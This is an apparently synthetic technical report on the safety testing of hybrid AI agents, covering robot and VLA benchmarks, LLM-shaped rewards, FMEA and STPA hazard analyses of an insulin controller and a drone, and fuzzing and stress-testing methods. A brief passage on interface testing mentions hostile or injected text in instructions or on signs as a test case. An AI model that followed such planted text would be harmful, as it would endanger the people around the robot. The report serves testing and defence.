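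*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight VLA models on simulated tasks where any safety violation ends the trial as a failure. The best model overall, π0.5, succeeded in 83% to 89% of trials on tasks that involve working with a person, but in 51% to 59% when it had to move around a human hand holding an object. At the hardest level of those hand-avoidance tasks, 10.0% of trials ended in a collision. Roughly four in five failures at that level had another cause, such as running out of time, so a low success rate does not necessarily mean a high accident rate.

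Cui and colleagues also showed two other models a picture and an instruction and counted how often they rejected hazardous requests. RoboBrain2.0 rejected 80% of openly malicious instructions but only 20% of subtle traps, so testing only the openly malicious ones would have overstated how often it rejects hazardous requests.

### Guidance used only in training

Even when a language model is used only to shape the reward during training, the choice of model can affect how the finished policy drives. In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained policies for a simulated highway. After each action, a small language model gave a score from 0 to 10, based only on the car's speed and the time to collision in its own lane. In one version, they rescaled this score to run from 0 to 1 and averaged it with the simulator's ordinary reward to get the training reward. They used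 the same prompt for two language models, and only the trained policy drove in the tests.

| Language model used in training | Runs without a collision (%) | Approximate average speed (metres per second) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 26.8 |
| Gemma3-12B | 99 | 22.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57 | 27.8 |

Each result comes from 100 test runs after 50,000 training steps. The baseline uses a single random seed, so another training run might give a noticeably different figure. The evidence that Qwen3-14B does worse than the other language model with this reward is stronger, because it did worse in all three road settings and at both training lengths.

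The 99% is less impressive than it looks because in this simulator the other cars pull ahead of a slow car and soon leave it with less traffic around it. On a real highway, slow driving could create hazards that the simulation leaves out.

There is a way to limit how much a language model's mistakes can distort the reward. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, apply a 1999 theorem about shaping. Suppose the language model gives each state s a progress score Φ(s). Instead of rewarding the score itself, the method rewards the change in score:

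extra reward = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. Over a long run, the discounted extra rewards add up as follows:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every score except the first cancels. All policies that start in the same state get the same total, so the best policy stays the best no matter how wrong the scores are.

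The guarantee covers only the best possible policy, which training may not find, and it preserves any flaw in the ordinary reward. It may also fail as Hounwanou and colleagues apply it, because their scores depend on the current subgoal as well as the state. Their formula uses the old subgoal for both scores in each step, so when the subgoal changes from g to h, the scores no longer cancel and, ignoring the discount, Φ(s, g) − Φ(s, h) is left over. If a finished subgoal scores 1 and a new one scores 0, the agent earns a bonus for finishing whatever the planner proposed, so a mistaken subgoal could change which policy is best. Scoring the next state against the new subgoal would fix this.

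Their training pilot used MiniGrid, a simple grid world, and they acknowledge it does not show that the method outperforms others. For now, a developer who uses a language model in training should train several policies with different random seeds for each candidate model, then test every policy as if no language model had been involved.

### Testing the interface between the parts

If the language model stays in use after training, its connection to the rest of the agent needs its own tests, in addition to those that come out of a hazard analysis. In each test, the tester should measure what the machine does, because a change in the text may have no effect on the machine's movements, and even a small change may have a large effect.

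| Test | What to do | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Send the same input many times | Some repeats lead to an unsafe action |
| Paraphrase | Reword the instruction and keep its meaning | A safe action becomes unsafe |
| Stray text | Add irrelevant or conflicting text to the prompt or scene | The agent follows the text or misses a hazard |
| Malformed output | Cut, misspell or remove parts of the model's answer | The agent acts unsafely on what is left |
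| Late answer | Delay, drop or reorder answers | The agent acts on advice about an earlier scene |
| Disagreement | Make the parts propose conflicting actions | The combined action is less safe than either proposal |
| Changed model | Repeat all tests after a change of model, prompt or settings | A task moves from safe to unsafe |

An average safety rate can hide how consistently a model produces safe plans for the same task. Zhan and colleagues sampled five plans for each task, and about 90% of the best models' plans were safe. If 10% of tasks always produced an unsafe plan and the rest never did, 90% of tasks would be safe on all five attempts. If every task instead had a 90% chance of a safe plan on each attempt, only 59% of tasks would be safe on all five (0.9⁵). The first problem is easy to find with one attempt per task, but finding the second takes many repeats. Developers should therefore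 report how many tasks were safe on every attempt.

Results for VLA models also vary somewhat across repeated measurements. In LIBERO-Safety, the standard deviation across three random seeds was mostly below 5 percentage points but reached 7.4 for π0.5 on one group of tasks. These figures describe whole groups of tasks, so they do not show how often the same scene ends safely in one run and badly in another.

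The evidence on paraphrase is mixed. Rabanser and colleagues found many language models sensitive to rewording in office-style tasks. Lyu and colleagues found that ordinary rewording, which they tested on a subset of ten scenarios, did little harm to most of the robot policies, while ambiguous instructions and injected commands did much more harm. In LIBERO-Safety's tasks with people, scores fell between the middle level and the level with paraphrased instructions, from 88.7% to 83.3% for π0.5 and from 83.3% to 59.3% for VLA-JEPA. But the two levels use different tasks, and the models weren't trained on the harder one, so wording may explain only part of the drop.

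A cleaner test would keep the scene fixed and change only the words. It should also include small rewordings that ought to change the action, such as replacing "next to the sink" with "in the sink", because an agent that ignored wording would pass a test of only paraphrases.

Irrelevant text can reduce safety without reducing performance. Zhang and colleagues added 2 to 64 useless actions to the list of available actions in 50 tasks. GPT-5-mini still produced working plans almost every time, but its share of safe plans fell by 22.9 percentage points. A test that measured only task success would have missed this drop. Developers also need to test conflicting text through each route by which it can reach the model. Lyu and colleagues put hostile text in the instruction, but a robot with a camera may also read text on a label or sign.

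Malformed output depends partly on model size. In the rule-translation test by Zhan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 made no syntax errors, whereas Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on modest hardware, had an error rate of 17.3%. How the surrounding code responds matters as much as the error. Suppose the plan is to open a drawer, put the knife in and close the drawer. If the code skips an unreadable last step, the knife is left in an open drawer. Testers can corrupt each step of a plan in turn and check that the agent stops or asks for a new plan.

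Readable output can also be wrong. Hounwanou and colleagues tested a planner on 20 MiniGrid tasks. Its answers were always readable, but its plans covered only 54.8% of the steps in hand-written reference plans. In their training pilot, the planner's wording did not match the vocabulary of the component that decides whether a step is finished. With such a mismatch, the agent could get stuck or move on too early even if each part passed its own test.

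The same planner took a median of 57.7 seconds per plan on a local machine. In that time, a person could walk about 80 metres and reach a spot the plan assumed was empty. Testers should delay the language model's answers by realistic amounts, including the longest delays seen in operation, and move people and objects in the meantime. They should also withhold the answer completely. To pass, an agent must discard answers about a scene that has changed and act safely while it waits.

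Testing how the agent handles disagreement between the learned policy and the language model takes little compute because the language model doesn't have to run. A tester can replace both components with simple programs that propose actions the tester has chosen, then feed the fusion rule thousands of combinations. This would expose a rule that averages two safe steering commands into one that causes a crash. In a planning agent, the equivalent test is to have the controller report that a step failed when the planner assumes it succeeded, or the reverse.

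Agreement between the parts doesn't prove that an action is safe either. Chen and colleagues used a vision-language model to judge whether a robot's task was hazardous. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard in their tests, but none of the hazards to property, such as throwing away a wallet. If the planner also misses hazards to property, both will approve such an action.

Changing a model's version or settings can invalidate earlier test results. In DESPITE, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting planned safely on 81.0% of the hard tasks. Its successor GPT-5.1, which Zhang and colleagues ran without extended reasoning, did so on 36.3%. Turning reasoning on for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp nearly tripled its share of safe plans, but also raised its share of plans that worked but were dangerous from 32.4% to 43.0%. Developers should keep the model version and settings fixed for each release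 and compare any replacement with the old model task by task, because a model with a higher average can still fail on tasks the old model handled safely.

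## How are possible failures identified before testing begins?

Tests could have caught the household robot that carried a candle past the towels only if they included a candle. Hazard analysis means listing such dangerous conditions from a description of the system, before anyone runs it. The most common method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), examines each part of the system, while the newer system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) examines the commands that pass between parts. STPA suits hybrid agents better, but little evidence shows how many real failures either method finds.

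### Going part by part

*Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) found that 75% of 62 published analyses used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and 10% used system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). In an FMEA, a team maps a process, lists the ways each step could fail, and scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, likelihood and detectability. A high detectability score means that the failure is hard to notice. The team multiplies the three scores and deals first with the failures that have the highest products.

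These three rows come from an analysis of lung radiotherapy at a British hospital, which Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021) describe in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*:

| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Detectability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff coach a patient's breathing when it isn't needed | 5 | 8 | 10 | 400 |
| Staff override a failed dose check | 9 | 4 | 10 | 360 |
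| Staff treat the wrong patient | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |

The most common cut-off in the review by Hindmarsh and colleagues was a product above 100. That cut-off would exclude failures such as treating the wrong patient, so many teams add a separate rule for severe failures.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) explain in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* why multiplying these scores is misleading. The scores only rank failures, so a severity of 8 is not twice as bad as a severity of 4. A failure with a severity of 3 and other scores of 8 and 8 has a product of 192, and so does a failure with a severity of 8 and other scores of 3 and 8. Adding one point of severity raises the first product to 256 but the second only to 216, although the second failure is far more severe.

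Neural networks pose a more basic problem for FMEA. The method works for a pump that can jam or a message that can arrive late because engineers know what each part is supposed to do. The policy in the insulin trial is a small network, but it has about 4,500 adjustable numbers, and none has a separate function that could fail. The network can also fail without anything breaking, because the same numbers can produce a good dose at noon and a harmful one at midnight.

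If a team treats the whole network as one part in a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the resulting row, "policy proposes the wrong dose", has no single severity, because a wrong dose can be trivial or fatal depending on the patient's state. The row's likelihood depends on how often the dangerous states occur, which the team still has to find out. FMEA remains useful for the sensors, pumps and communication links around the network.

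### Asking when a command is unsafe

STPA treats an accident as a failure of control. It grew out of an accident model that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson proposed in the early 2000s. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) sets out the steps of STPA and applies them to three AI systems, including an insulin controller trained by reinforcement learning.

The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as a patient's death, and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands what, and what information comes back. A controller can be a program, a person or an organisation. For each command, the analysts ask four questions. Braking in a driverless car makes a simple example:

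- Is it unsafe to withhold the command? The car doesn't brake when a pedestrian steps out.
- Is it unsafe to give it? The car brakes hard on a clear motorway with a lorry close behind.
- Is it unsafe at the wrong time? The car brakes too late to stop.
- Is it unsafe to hold it too long or end it too soon? The car releases the brake while the pedestrian is still crossing.

Each answer that leads to a hazard becomes an unsafe control action. A full entry lists the controller, the command, how it is unsafe, the context and the hazard. The analysts then look for causes, such as missing information or a controller's mistaken picture of the situation, and write requirements to prevent them.

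Analysts can answer the four questions without looking inside a network, because the questions concern only its outputs and the context. Two of the adaptations that Rismani and colleagues propose matter for hybrid agents. First, analysts should not assume that a component's role is fixed, since an adviser that people are obliged to follow is in effect a controller. The insulin adviser, for example, has at least half the weight whenever it really disagrees with the policy. Second, analysts should look for losses caused by retraining and updates, which can change what a component does after the analysis.

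### RL-STPA and the delivery drone

Finding causes is harder when the controller is a neural network, because people can't tell from its code why it produces a given action. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) replaces much of the code analysis with experiments. It demonstrates the method on a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest and has a learned policy but no language model.

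The analysis starts with requirements. The drone must fly no faster than 15 metres per second (m/s), stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, and deliver its package within 0.5 metres of the target. The losses are injury, property damage, damage to the drone, and a failed mission. The hazards are flying too close to an obstacle, missing the destination, and failing to recover from an excessive manoeuvre.

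Next, the researchers divide the mission into three subtasks: takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. The policy learns the whole mission at once, over 20 million training steps, but they can test each subtask separately. For obstacle avoidance, the drone starts at a fixed distance from a tree and must reach the same distance on the far side.

The four questions then produce four unsafe control actions for this subtask. The drone may fail to avoid an obstacle, swerve when there is none, react too late, or turn with too little force. To find out when and why these happen, the method disturbs the simulation over a grid of values:

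| What is disturbed | Range |
|---|---|
| Sensors | Random noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.5; up to 50% of the view blocked; delays of up to 5 frames |
| Motors | Delays of up to 5 time steps; random noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.5 |
| Surroundings | Wind of up to 40 miles per hour (18 m/s); fog from none to full density; moving obstacles |

A full grid soon requires a very large number of flights. Five levels for each of the seven numerical disturbances make 78,125 combinations, and flying each one 20 times would take about 1.6 million flights. The published results cover only changes in the wind and the arrangement of trees.

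With a single tree, the success rate was 100% in still air and at 2.25 m/s, 95% at 4.5 m/s, 55% at 9 m/s and 40% at 18 m/s. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, it was 90%. Senczyszyn and colleagues traced most of the failures to turns of the wrong strength. They scored close passes with a penalty that grows as the drone nears the obstacle:

penalty = −5 × (0.25 − distance) / 0.25

A pass at 0.10 metres, for example, scores −3.

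The last step uses the findings to revise training. The researchers added stages with increasing wind, each lasting 3 million steps, and changed the reward to penalize close passes. The paper doesn't give the outcome, but Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025) report in an earlier set of slides, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, that training with wind raised success from 55% to 95%. They don't report whether the retrained drone kept its distance from trees or flew as well as before in calm air. Because retraining changes the whole policy, every subtask needs testing again.

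Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the original drone is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 m/s, around obstacles like those in training. Their own results don't support this. One flight in 20 failed at that wind speed, and a drone that failed 14% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 20 flights in a row. More importantly, the paper reports that the drone came closer than 0.25 metres to the tree even in still air, although every flight counted as a success. That is the first hazard on the researchers' own list. (The slides say the drone kept its distance in this condition, and the two accounts need reconciling.)

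The choice of subtasks is another weak point. The researchers chose them by hand from successful flights, which can miss a phase that occurs only when something goes wrong. For instance, none of the three subtasks is devoted to recovering from an excessive manoeuvre, although failing to recover is a listed hazard. Starting each test at a fixed distance may also hide problems in the handover between phases, such as a drone that reaches the trees too fast. If a language model chose the route, testers would need to start the subtask from the positions and speeds its plans produce.

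Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't guarantee finding every failure. They also did not compare it with ordinary testing, so it is unclear whether the analysis found anything that a routine wind test would have missed.

### Unsafe actions in the insulin controller

A hybrid agent is in one respect easier to analyse than the drone, because its components exchange signals that an analyst can name. The insulin paper by Lops and colleagues contains no STPA, but it describes the signals between the policy, adviser, fusion rule and guard in enough detail for a partial one:

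| Controller | How it is unsafe | Unsafe control action | Hazard | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Given | Recommends a correction while an earlier dose is still taking effect | Too much insulin | Its input leaves out active insulin |
| Policy | Too late | Raises delivery only when glucose is already climbing after a meal | Too little insulin | Its input leaves out announced carbohydrates |
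| Fusion rule | Given | Adds insulin when the policy proposes none because enough is already active | Too much insulin | The weights ignore which component has the relevant information |
| Fusion rule | Withheld | Removes half or more of the policy's dose when glucose is high | Too little insulin | The code may treat a silent adviser as proposing zero |
| Guard | Too late | Stops delivery only below 90 mg/dL, when earlier insulin has yet to act | Too much insulin | Its stop rule ignores active insulin |
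| Guard | Held too long | Lets the pump keep running after glucose falls below 90 mg/dL | Too much insulin | The limit on changes may override the stop rule |

Lops and colleagues also mention a "trend attenuation" rule but don't define it, so it may prevent some of the guard's late stops.

Reading across the rows shows that the policy never receives meal announcements and the adviser never learned to act on them. A patient could therefore announce a large meal without any part of the controller acting on it until glucose rose. This gap is easy to miss when looking at one component at a time.

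The adviser's and fusion rule's unsafe doses can also combine to harm a patient while every component does what its designers specified. Suppose glucose is 180 mg/dL and the insulin already active will bring it down to 120. The pump is off, and the policy correctly proposes no more insulin. The adviser follows its formula and recommends 4 units, or 0.267 units per minute for 15 minutes. If the policy's spread is at least 0.05, the fusion rule gives:

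0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.267 = 0.16 units per minute

The guard lets the rate rise by 0.03 at each three-minute step, so it reaches 0.15 after five steps. If a silent adviser then counts as zero and the limit on changes also applies to decreases, the rate falls back to zero over the next five steps. The pump delivers:

3 × (0.03 + 0.06 + 0.09 + 0.12 + 0.15 + 0.12 + 0.09 + 0.06 + 0.03) = 2.25 units

If each extra unit lowers this patient's glucose by 30 mg/dL, their glucose falls to a dangerously low level of about 52 instead of 120. The guard's stop rule doesn't prevent this, because the pump has already stopped by the time glucose falls below 90. Each component passes its own test, but no requirement limits the total insulin to what the patient needs.

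### From a table row to a test

To turn a row into a test, an engineer uses the context as the starting conditions, measures the hazard, and sets a limit that counts as failure. The adviser's row could become this requirement: *when active insulin is already enough to bring glucose into range, the controller must not add a dose that makes it fall below range.*

A test could start each virtual patient at 150, 180, 210 or 240 mg/dL, with one to six units of insulin still active from a dose given 30, 60 or 90 minutes earlier, and no food. That makes 72 starting conditions per patient, or 720 for ten patients. The tester simulates five hours from each condition twice, once with the hybrid and once with the pump held at the patient's normal background rate. The hybrid fails if true glucose falls below 70 mg/dL in its run but not in the comparison run. Without the comparison, the tester might blame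 the hybrid for low glucose that the earlier dose would have caused.

The last row leads to a much simpler requirement: *after a reading below 90 mg/dL, the guard must command zero insulin at the next step, whatever the previous rate.* Testing this requires no virtual patient, policy or language model. A program can set the previous rate to each value from 0.01 to 2.00 units per minute, in steps of 0.01, and send the guard a reading of 89. If the limit on changes overrides the stop rule, every starting rate above 0.03 will fail.

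Engineers often know which conditions matter without knowing the exact thresholds. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021) describes one way to set them. Engineers and clinicians write temporal logic rules for when an insulin command is unsafe, and a learning method then refines the thresholds using simulated runs. The rules are meant for monitoring during operation, but a tester could also use them as pass/fail criteria.

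A precise safety rule can still miss some hazards. In *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety*, Odinokov and Yavorskiy (2026) imagine a humanoid robot in a kindergarten, where a child could bump a table and knock a can off it. They turn this hazard into a rule that objects must be at least 10 centimetres from the edge, and propose generating simulated scenes that a program can label as safe or unsafe. A robot could follow that rule and still leave a knife within a child's reach, so sharp objects need a separate rule.

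### Do these analyses find real failures?

Some of the clearest evidence comes from hospitals, where researchers have compared FMEA lists with incident reports, though none of these cases involved a hybrid agent. In the study by Shebl and colleagues, two teams analysed the use of two antibiotics. Their lists covered 13 of 22 relevant incidents, and seven of the nine they missed were omitted doses. The reports covered the three years to January 2009 and the teams met that year, so the teams missed a kind of failure that had already happened repeatedly in their own organisation.

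Gilmore and Rowbottom found that an FMEA that took about 30 hours of staff time covered 25 of 38 radiotherapy incidents. The 13 it missed included six delays and two cases where staff did not take a required image. In STPA, analysts explicitly look for commands that come late or not at all, so it might have caught many of these omissions. But incidents are easy to sort into categories afterwards, and neither study had a second team try STPA on the same process.

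Both studies relied on voluntary reports, mostly of events that did little or no harm, so they show little about how well FMEA predicts rare disasters. Evidence on STPA is more favourable but less precise. Teikari's 2014 comparison for the Finnish research centre VTT reports that, in some systems, STPA found faults that traditional methods had missed. *Mapping a Better Future with STPA* (Klein, 2025) says that using STPA during design prevented major incidents at Google. This claim is difficult to check because it is a company's account of outages that didn't happen.

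Rismani and colleagues compared their results with published literature and experts' views. This comparison can show that a hazard is plausible, but not how many hazards the analysis missed. Hindmarsh and colleagues conclude that FMEA and STPA can identify different causes and remedies. For a hybrid agent, FMEA makes sense for the hardware and STPA for the whole system.

Researchers have also begun to analyse software agents built on language models. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists fifteen kinds of failure, including reasoning that drifts over many steps, calls to the wrong tool, and changes in behaviour after an update. Analysts can use such a list to find possible causes when they reach the language model in their diagram. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Kang and Hong, 2026) proposes using STPA to find hazards such as leaked data or overwritten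 records, then preventing them with enforceable rules on where data may go and in what order the agent may use its tools. The same approach could apply to a robot's planner, with skills in place of tools.

Language models can also do some of the analysis. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* that language models completed STPA tasks with high accuracy when tested on analyses that engineers and researchers had built. Using the models this way saves time, but agreement with human analysts does not show that a model would find what those analysts missed.

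*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action. The language model must fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply. Models from five vendors listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. The blank entries prevent the model from skipping a combination, but only for controllers and commands already in the diagram, which the model also writes. If the model left the fusion rule out of the insulin diagram, the tool would create no entries for it.

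Tetteh and colleagues also used the tool to analyse its own design and compared the results with 29 safety principles for tools of this kind, such as keeping a log of every model call. A pair of stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, recovered 26 of the principles, while a weaker pair recovered 15, so the choice of model affects how much an analysis covers. However, the principles were the researchers' own and a program searched for matching wording, so the scores don't measure how many real accidents the tool would predict.

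The researchers also warn that language models can cite safety standards that don't exist or write requirements too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". An engineer should check the diagram for missing controllers before the model fills in any entries, and should check every requirement the model writes.

### The limits of imagination

The main objection to hazard analysis is that people list only what they can imagine. The antibiotic teams failed to list omitted doses, which were common and familiar, so a strange interaction between two neural networks could be much harder to foresee. STPA reduces this problem by having analysts ask the same questions about every command. These questions prompt them to consider when carrying an object is unsafe, but they still have to think of the lit candle and the towels themselves. A language model used as a second analyst may add ideas,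 but it could miss some of the same hazards as the language model inside the agent.

Defenders of hazard analysis can reply that it directs the search for failures without replacing it. An article on Google's reliability engineering, published by the computing association USENIX, describes any hazard analysis as a model of the system, a theory of how problems arise, and a search method. For a learned policy, much of that search has to happen in simulation, where a program can try combinations that no analyst would think of. But the program needs a definition of failure, which the hazard analysis supplies. A program that checked only for crashes would count the drone's close passes in still air as successes, while the 0.25-metre limit from the analysis makes them failures.

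This reply works only if analysts update the analysis with what they learn from testing and operation. Gilmore and Rowbottom added four failure modes to their list after reading the incident reports. Developers of a hybrid agent should do the same after each unexpected failure, and check whether the analysis had left out a context, a command or a controller. Leaving out a controller is the most serious, because the analysts have not asked any of the four questions about its commands.

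## How are rare failures found in simulation?

The simplest way to look for failures in simulation is to run the agent in randomly chosen conditions, but this works badly when failures are rare. If one run in 100,000 fails, 10,000 random runs have a 90% chance of showing no failures. A tester would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At a minute per run, that would take one computer about seven months.

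Testers can search for rare failures more effectively by using the results of earlier runs to choose the next one. An article from the Stanford AI Lab describes three goals for such testing. Falsification looks for any conditions that make the agent break a requirement. Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the failure with the highest probability. Failure-probability estimation estimates the probability that any failure occurs. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026) presents methods from several fields in one mathematical framework.

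### Turning a requirement into a score

To steer a search, a tester needs a number that shows which of two safe runs came closer to failing. The delivery drone in the RL-STPA study had to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles at all times. For this requirement, the score of a run is:

score = smallest value of (distance − 0.25) over the run

Suppose the drone is 0.90, 0.40, 0.31 and 0.60 metres from a tree at successive moments. Its score is the smallest distance, 0.31, minus the required clearance of 0.25. That gives 0.06, a pass with six centimetres to spare. A run with a closest approach of 0.10 metres scores −0.15, which is a failure. The search looks for runs with the lowest possible score. A pass-or-fail result would be the same for margins of six centimetres and three metres, so it would not guide the search towards failures.

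*Semi-formal Validation of CPS* (Dang, 2018) calls this kind of score robustness, the extent to which a run satisfies a formal requirement. A program can compute it piece by piece from a temporal logic formula. "Always" becomes the smallest value over time, "eventually" becomes the largest, and "and" becomes the smaller of two scores. For example, the requirement that the package eventually gets within 0.5 metres of its target becomes the largest value over time of (0.5 − distance to target).

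Combining requirements in one search is a problem when they are measured in different units. Suppose a flight has 0.06 metres to spare on a distance limit of 0.25 metres, and 2 metres per second to spare on a speed limit of 15. The search would concentrate on distance, because 0.06 is the smaller number. If the tester divides each margin by its limit, the numbers become 0.24 and 0.13, and the search would concentrate on speed. Running a separate search for each requirement avoids the problem.

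The agent's training reward is a poor measure of safety. Zolfagharian (2024), in *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*, distinguishes functional faults, in which the agent reaches an unsafe state, from reward faults, in which it earns too little reward. A car that ignores a stop sign may arrive sooner and earn more reward, so a search for low rewards would miss it.

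Language models can make the score less useful as a guide. If a planner can only put a knife in a drawer or on the table, the score may stay flat until a small change in wording flips the choice. In such cases, a tester can repeat each test several times and use the share of runs that fail as the score.

### Ways to search

Mutation-based fuzzing starts with a pool of test conditions, changes one of them slightly and runs the agent. If the result looks promising, the fuzzer adds the new conditions to the pool. For the drone, a flight in a wind of 6 metres per second with trees 2 metres apart might score 0.40. Raising the wind to 7 metres per second might lower the score to 0.25, and then moving the trees to 1.8 metres apart might lower it to −0.02, a failure. The method is fast, but it can get stuck producing variations on one failure.

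Diversity search divides the possible tests into cells, such as combinations of wind speed and tree spacing, and keeps the worst run in each cell. The goal is to fill as many cells as possible with bad runs, so a failure in an empty cell counts for more than another failure in a filled one.

A search can also train a small model to predict which tests will fail. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) tried this on four vision-language-action (VLA) models that had to pick up objects in a simulator. One version of the method ranks candidate scenes by how much they differ from earlier ones, then runs the first one predicted to cause a failure. For GR00T-N1.6, 65.3% of the scenes chosen this way led to failure, compared with 35.6% of random scenes. Nearly all of the gain came from the predictor. Choosing varied scenes without it raised the share of failures by at most 1.5 percentage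 points for the three models that did not already fail almost every time.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the likeliest path to failure. A second learner controls the surroundings, such as the movements of a pedestrian or the noise in a sensor, and learns by trial and error to make the agent fail without doing anything too improbable. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as:

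maximize P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t), subject to s_t being a failure

Here P is the probability of the whole path, s is the state of the simulation and a is the second learner's action at each step. Suppose a pedestrian's sideways movement at each step follows a normal distribution, and two three-step paths both end in a collision. On the first path, the pedestrian makes a single jump of five standard deviations. On the second, the pedestrian makes three moves of two standard deviations each. The logarithm of the probability falls by half the square of each deviation, a total of 12.5 for the first path and 6 for the second. The second path is therefore about 665 times as likely (e^6.5), and is the more useful one to find.

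Koren and Corso (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the probability of any other. This limit applies to each failure path, not to the total probability of failure. If the most likely path has a probability of one in a million, a thousand others could each have a probability of one in two million, and the total probability of failure would be about one in 2,000. The limit also holds only if the second learner has found the most likely path, which trial-and-error learning doesn't guarantee.

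*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) applies the method to a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions. It also describes a version that finds failures that occur in one system but not in another. This version suits hybrid agents well. For the insulin controller, it could search for meals and patients for which the hybrid causes low glucose but the policy alone does not, as happened with patient adult005.

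Adaptive stress testing tends to find the same types of failure repeatedly, and to find collisions that no driver could have avoided. Corso, Du and colleagues described both problems in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) and reduced them by building knowledge of driving into the search.

### A comparison of six methods

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared random testing with five published fuzzing methods on three simulated tasks. The agents were learned policies without language models. In random tests, the agent failed 1.1% of the time in MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley; 1.6% in BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot crosses rough ground; and 7.2% in CARLA, a city driving simulator. Failures in MountainCar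 and CARLA include running out of time.

Each method had 12 hours per task, and the researchers repeated every experiment five times. The table gives the average number of distinct crashes, with the share of tests that produced them in brackets:

| Method | How it chooses tests | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | At random | 5,731 (0.91%) | 8,026 (1.81%) | 157 (6.61%) |
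| MDPFuzz | Fast mutation of promising tests | 5,861 (1.31%) | 11,945 (3.32%) | 291 (15.19%) |
| QDFuzz | Diversity search | 5,455 (1.20%) | 7,330 (5.56%) | 195 (9.02%) |
| G-Model | A generative model proposes unusual situations | 1,210 (0.49%) | 1,050 (1.04%) | 188 (7.92%) |
| CureFuzz | Mutation that favours unfamiliar situations | 1,045 (1.21%) | 1,000 (1.14%) | 140 (6.33%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | Stops runs that resemble earlier ones | 1,048 (1.21%) | 97 (1.32%) | 77 (3.81%) |

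MDPFuzz found the most crashes on every task, and random testing came second on the two simpler ones. These two methods did well largely because they ran tests faster. On BipedalWalker, random testing ran about 445,000 tests, while SeqDivFuzz, which spends time comparing runs, ran 7,400. QDFuzz produced crashes in a larger share of its tests than MDPFuzz, but ran only about a third as many tests. With a slower simulator, QDFuzz might have found more crashes than MDPFuzz.

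CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 crashes on BipedalWalker in every repeat, the same as the number of starting conditions it was given. It probably drops each starting condition after the first crash, so its total reflects this design choice as well as its ability to find failures.

On CARLA, all the methods ran roughly 2,000 tests, so their results depended more on which tests they chose than on how many they ran. MDPFuzz found nearly twice as many crashes as random testing, but its results varied greatly between repeats. It found 96 more crashes than QDFuzz, which is about the standard error of the difference, so five repeats are too few to tell which of the two is better on this task.

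These agents also fail too often for the benchmark to be very informative about rare failures. If the CARLA agent had failed once in 100,000 runs, the 2,377 random tests would have had about a 2% chance of including a failure. The guided methods would usually have had no early failure to build on, and their ranking could have been quite different.

### Number against variety

A thousand versions of one crash tell a developer little more than the first. Kang and colleagues therefore had a program group similar crashes, once by their starting conditions and once by how the agent moved before the crash. These are the average numbers of groups:

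| Method | BipedalWalker, starting conditions | BipedalWalker, movements | CARLA, starting conditions | CARLA, movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |

The grouping method needs at least two groups, so 2.0 is probably the lowest possible score. On MountainCar, no method scored above 2.8 on either measure.

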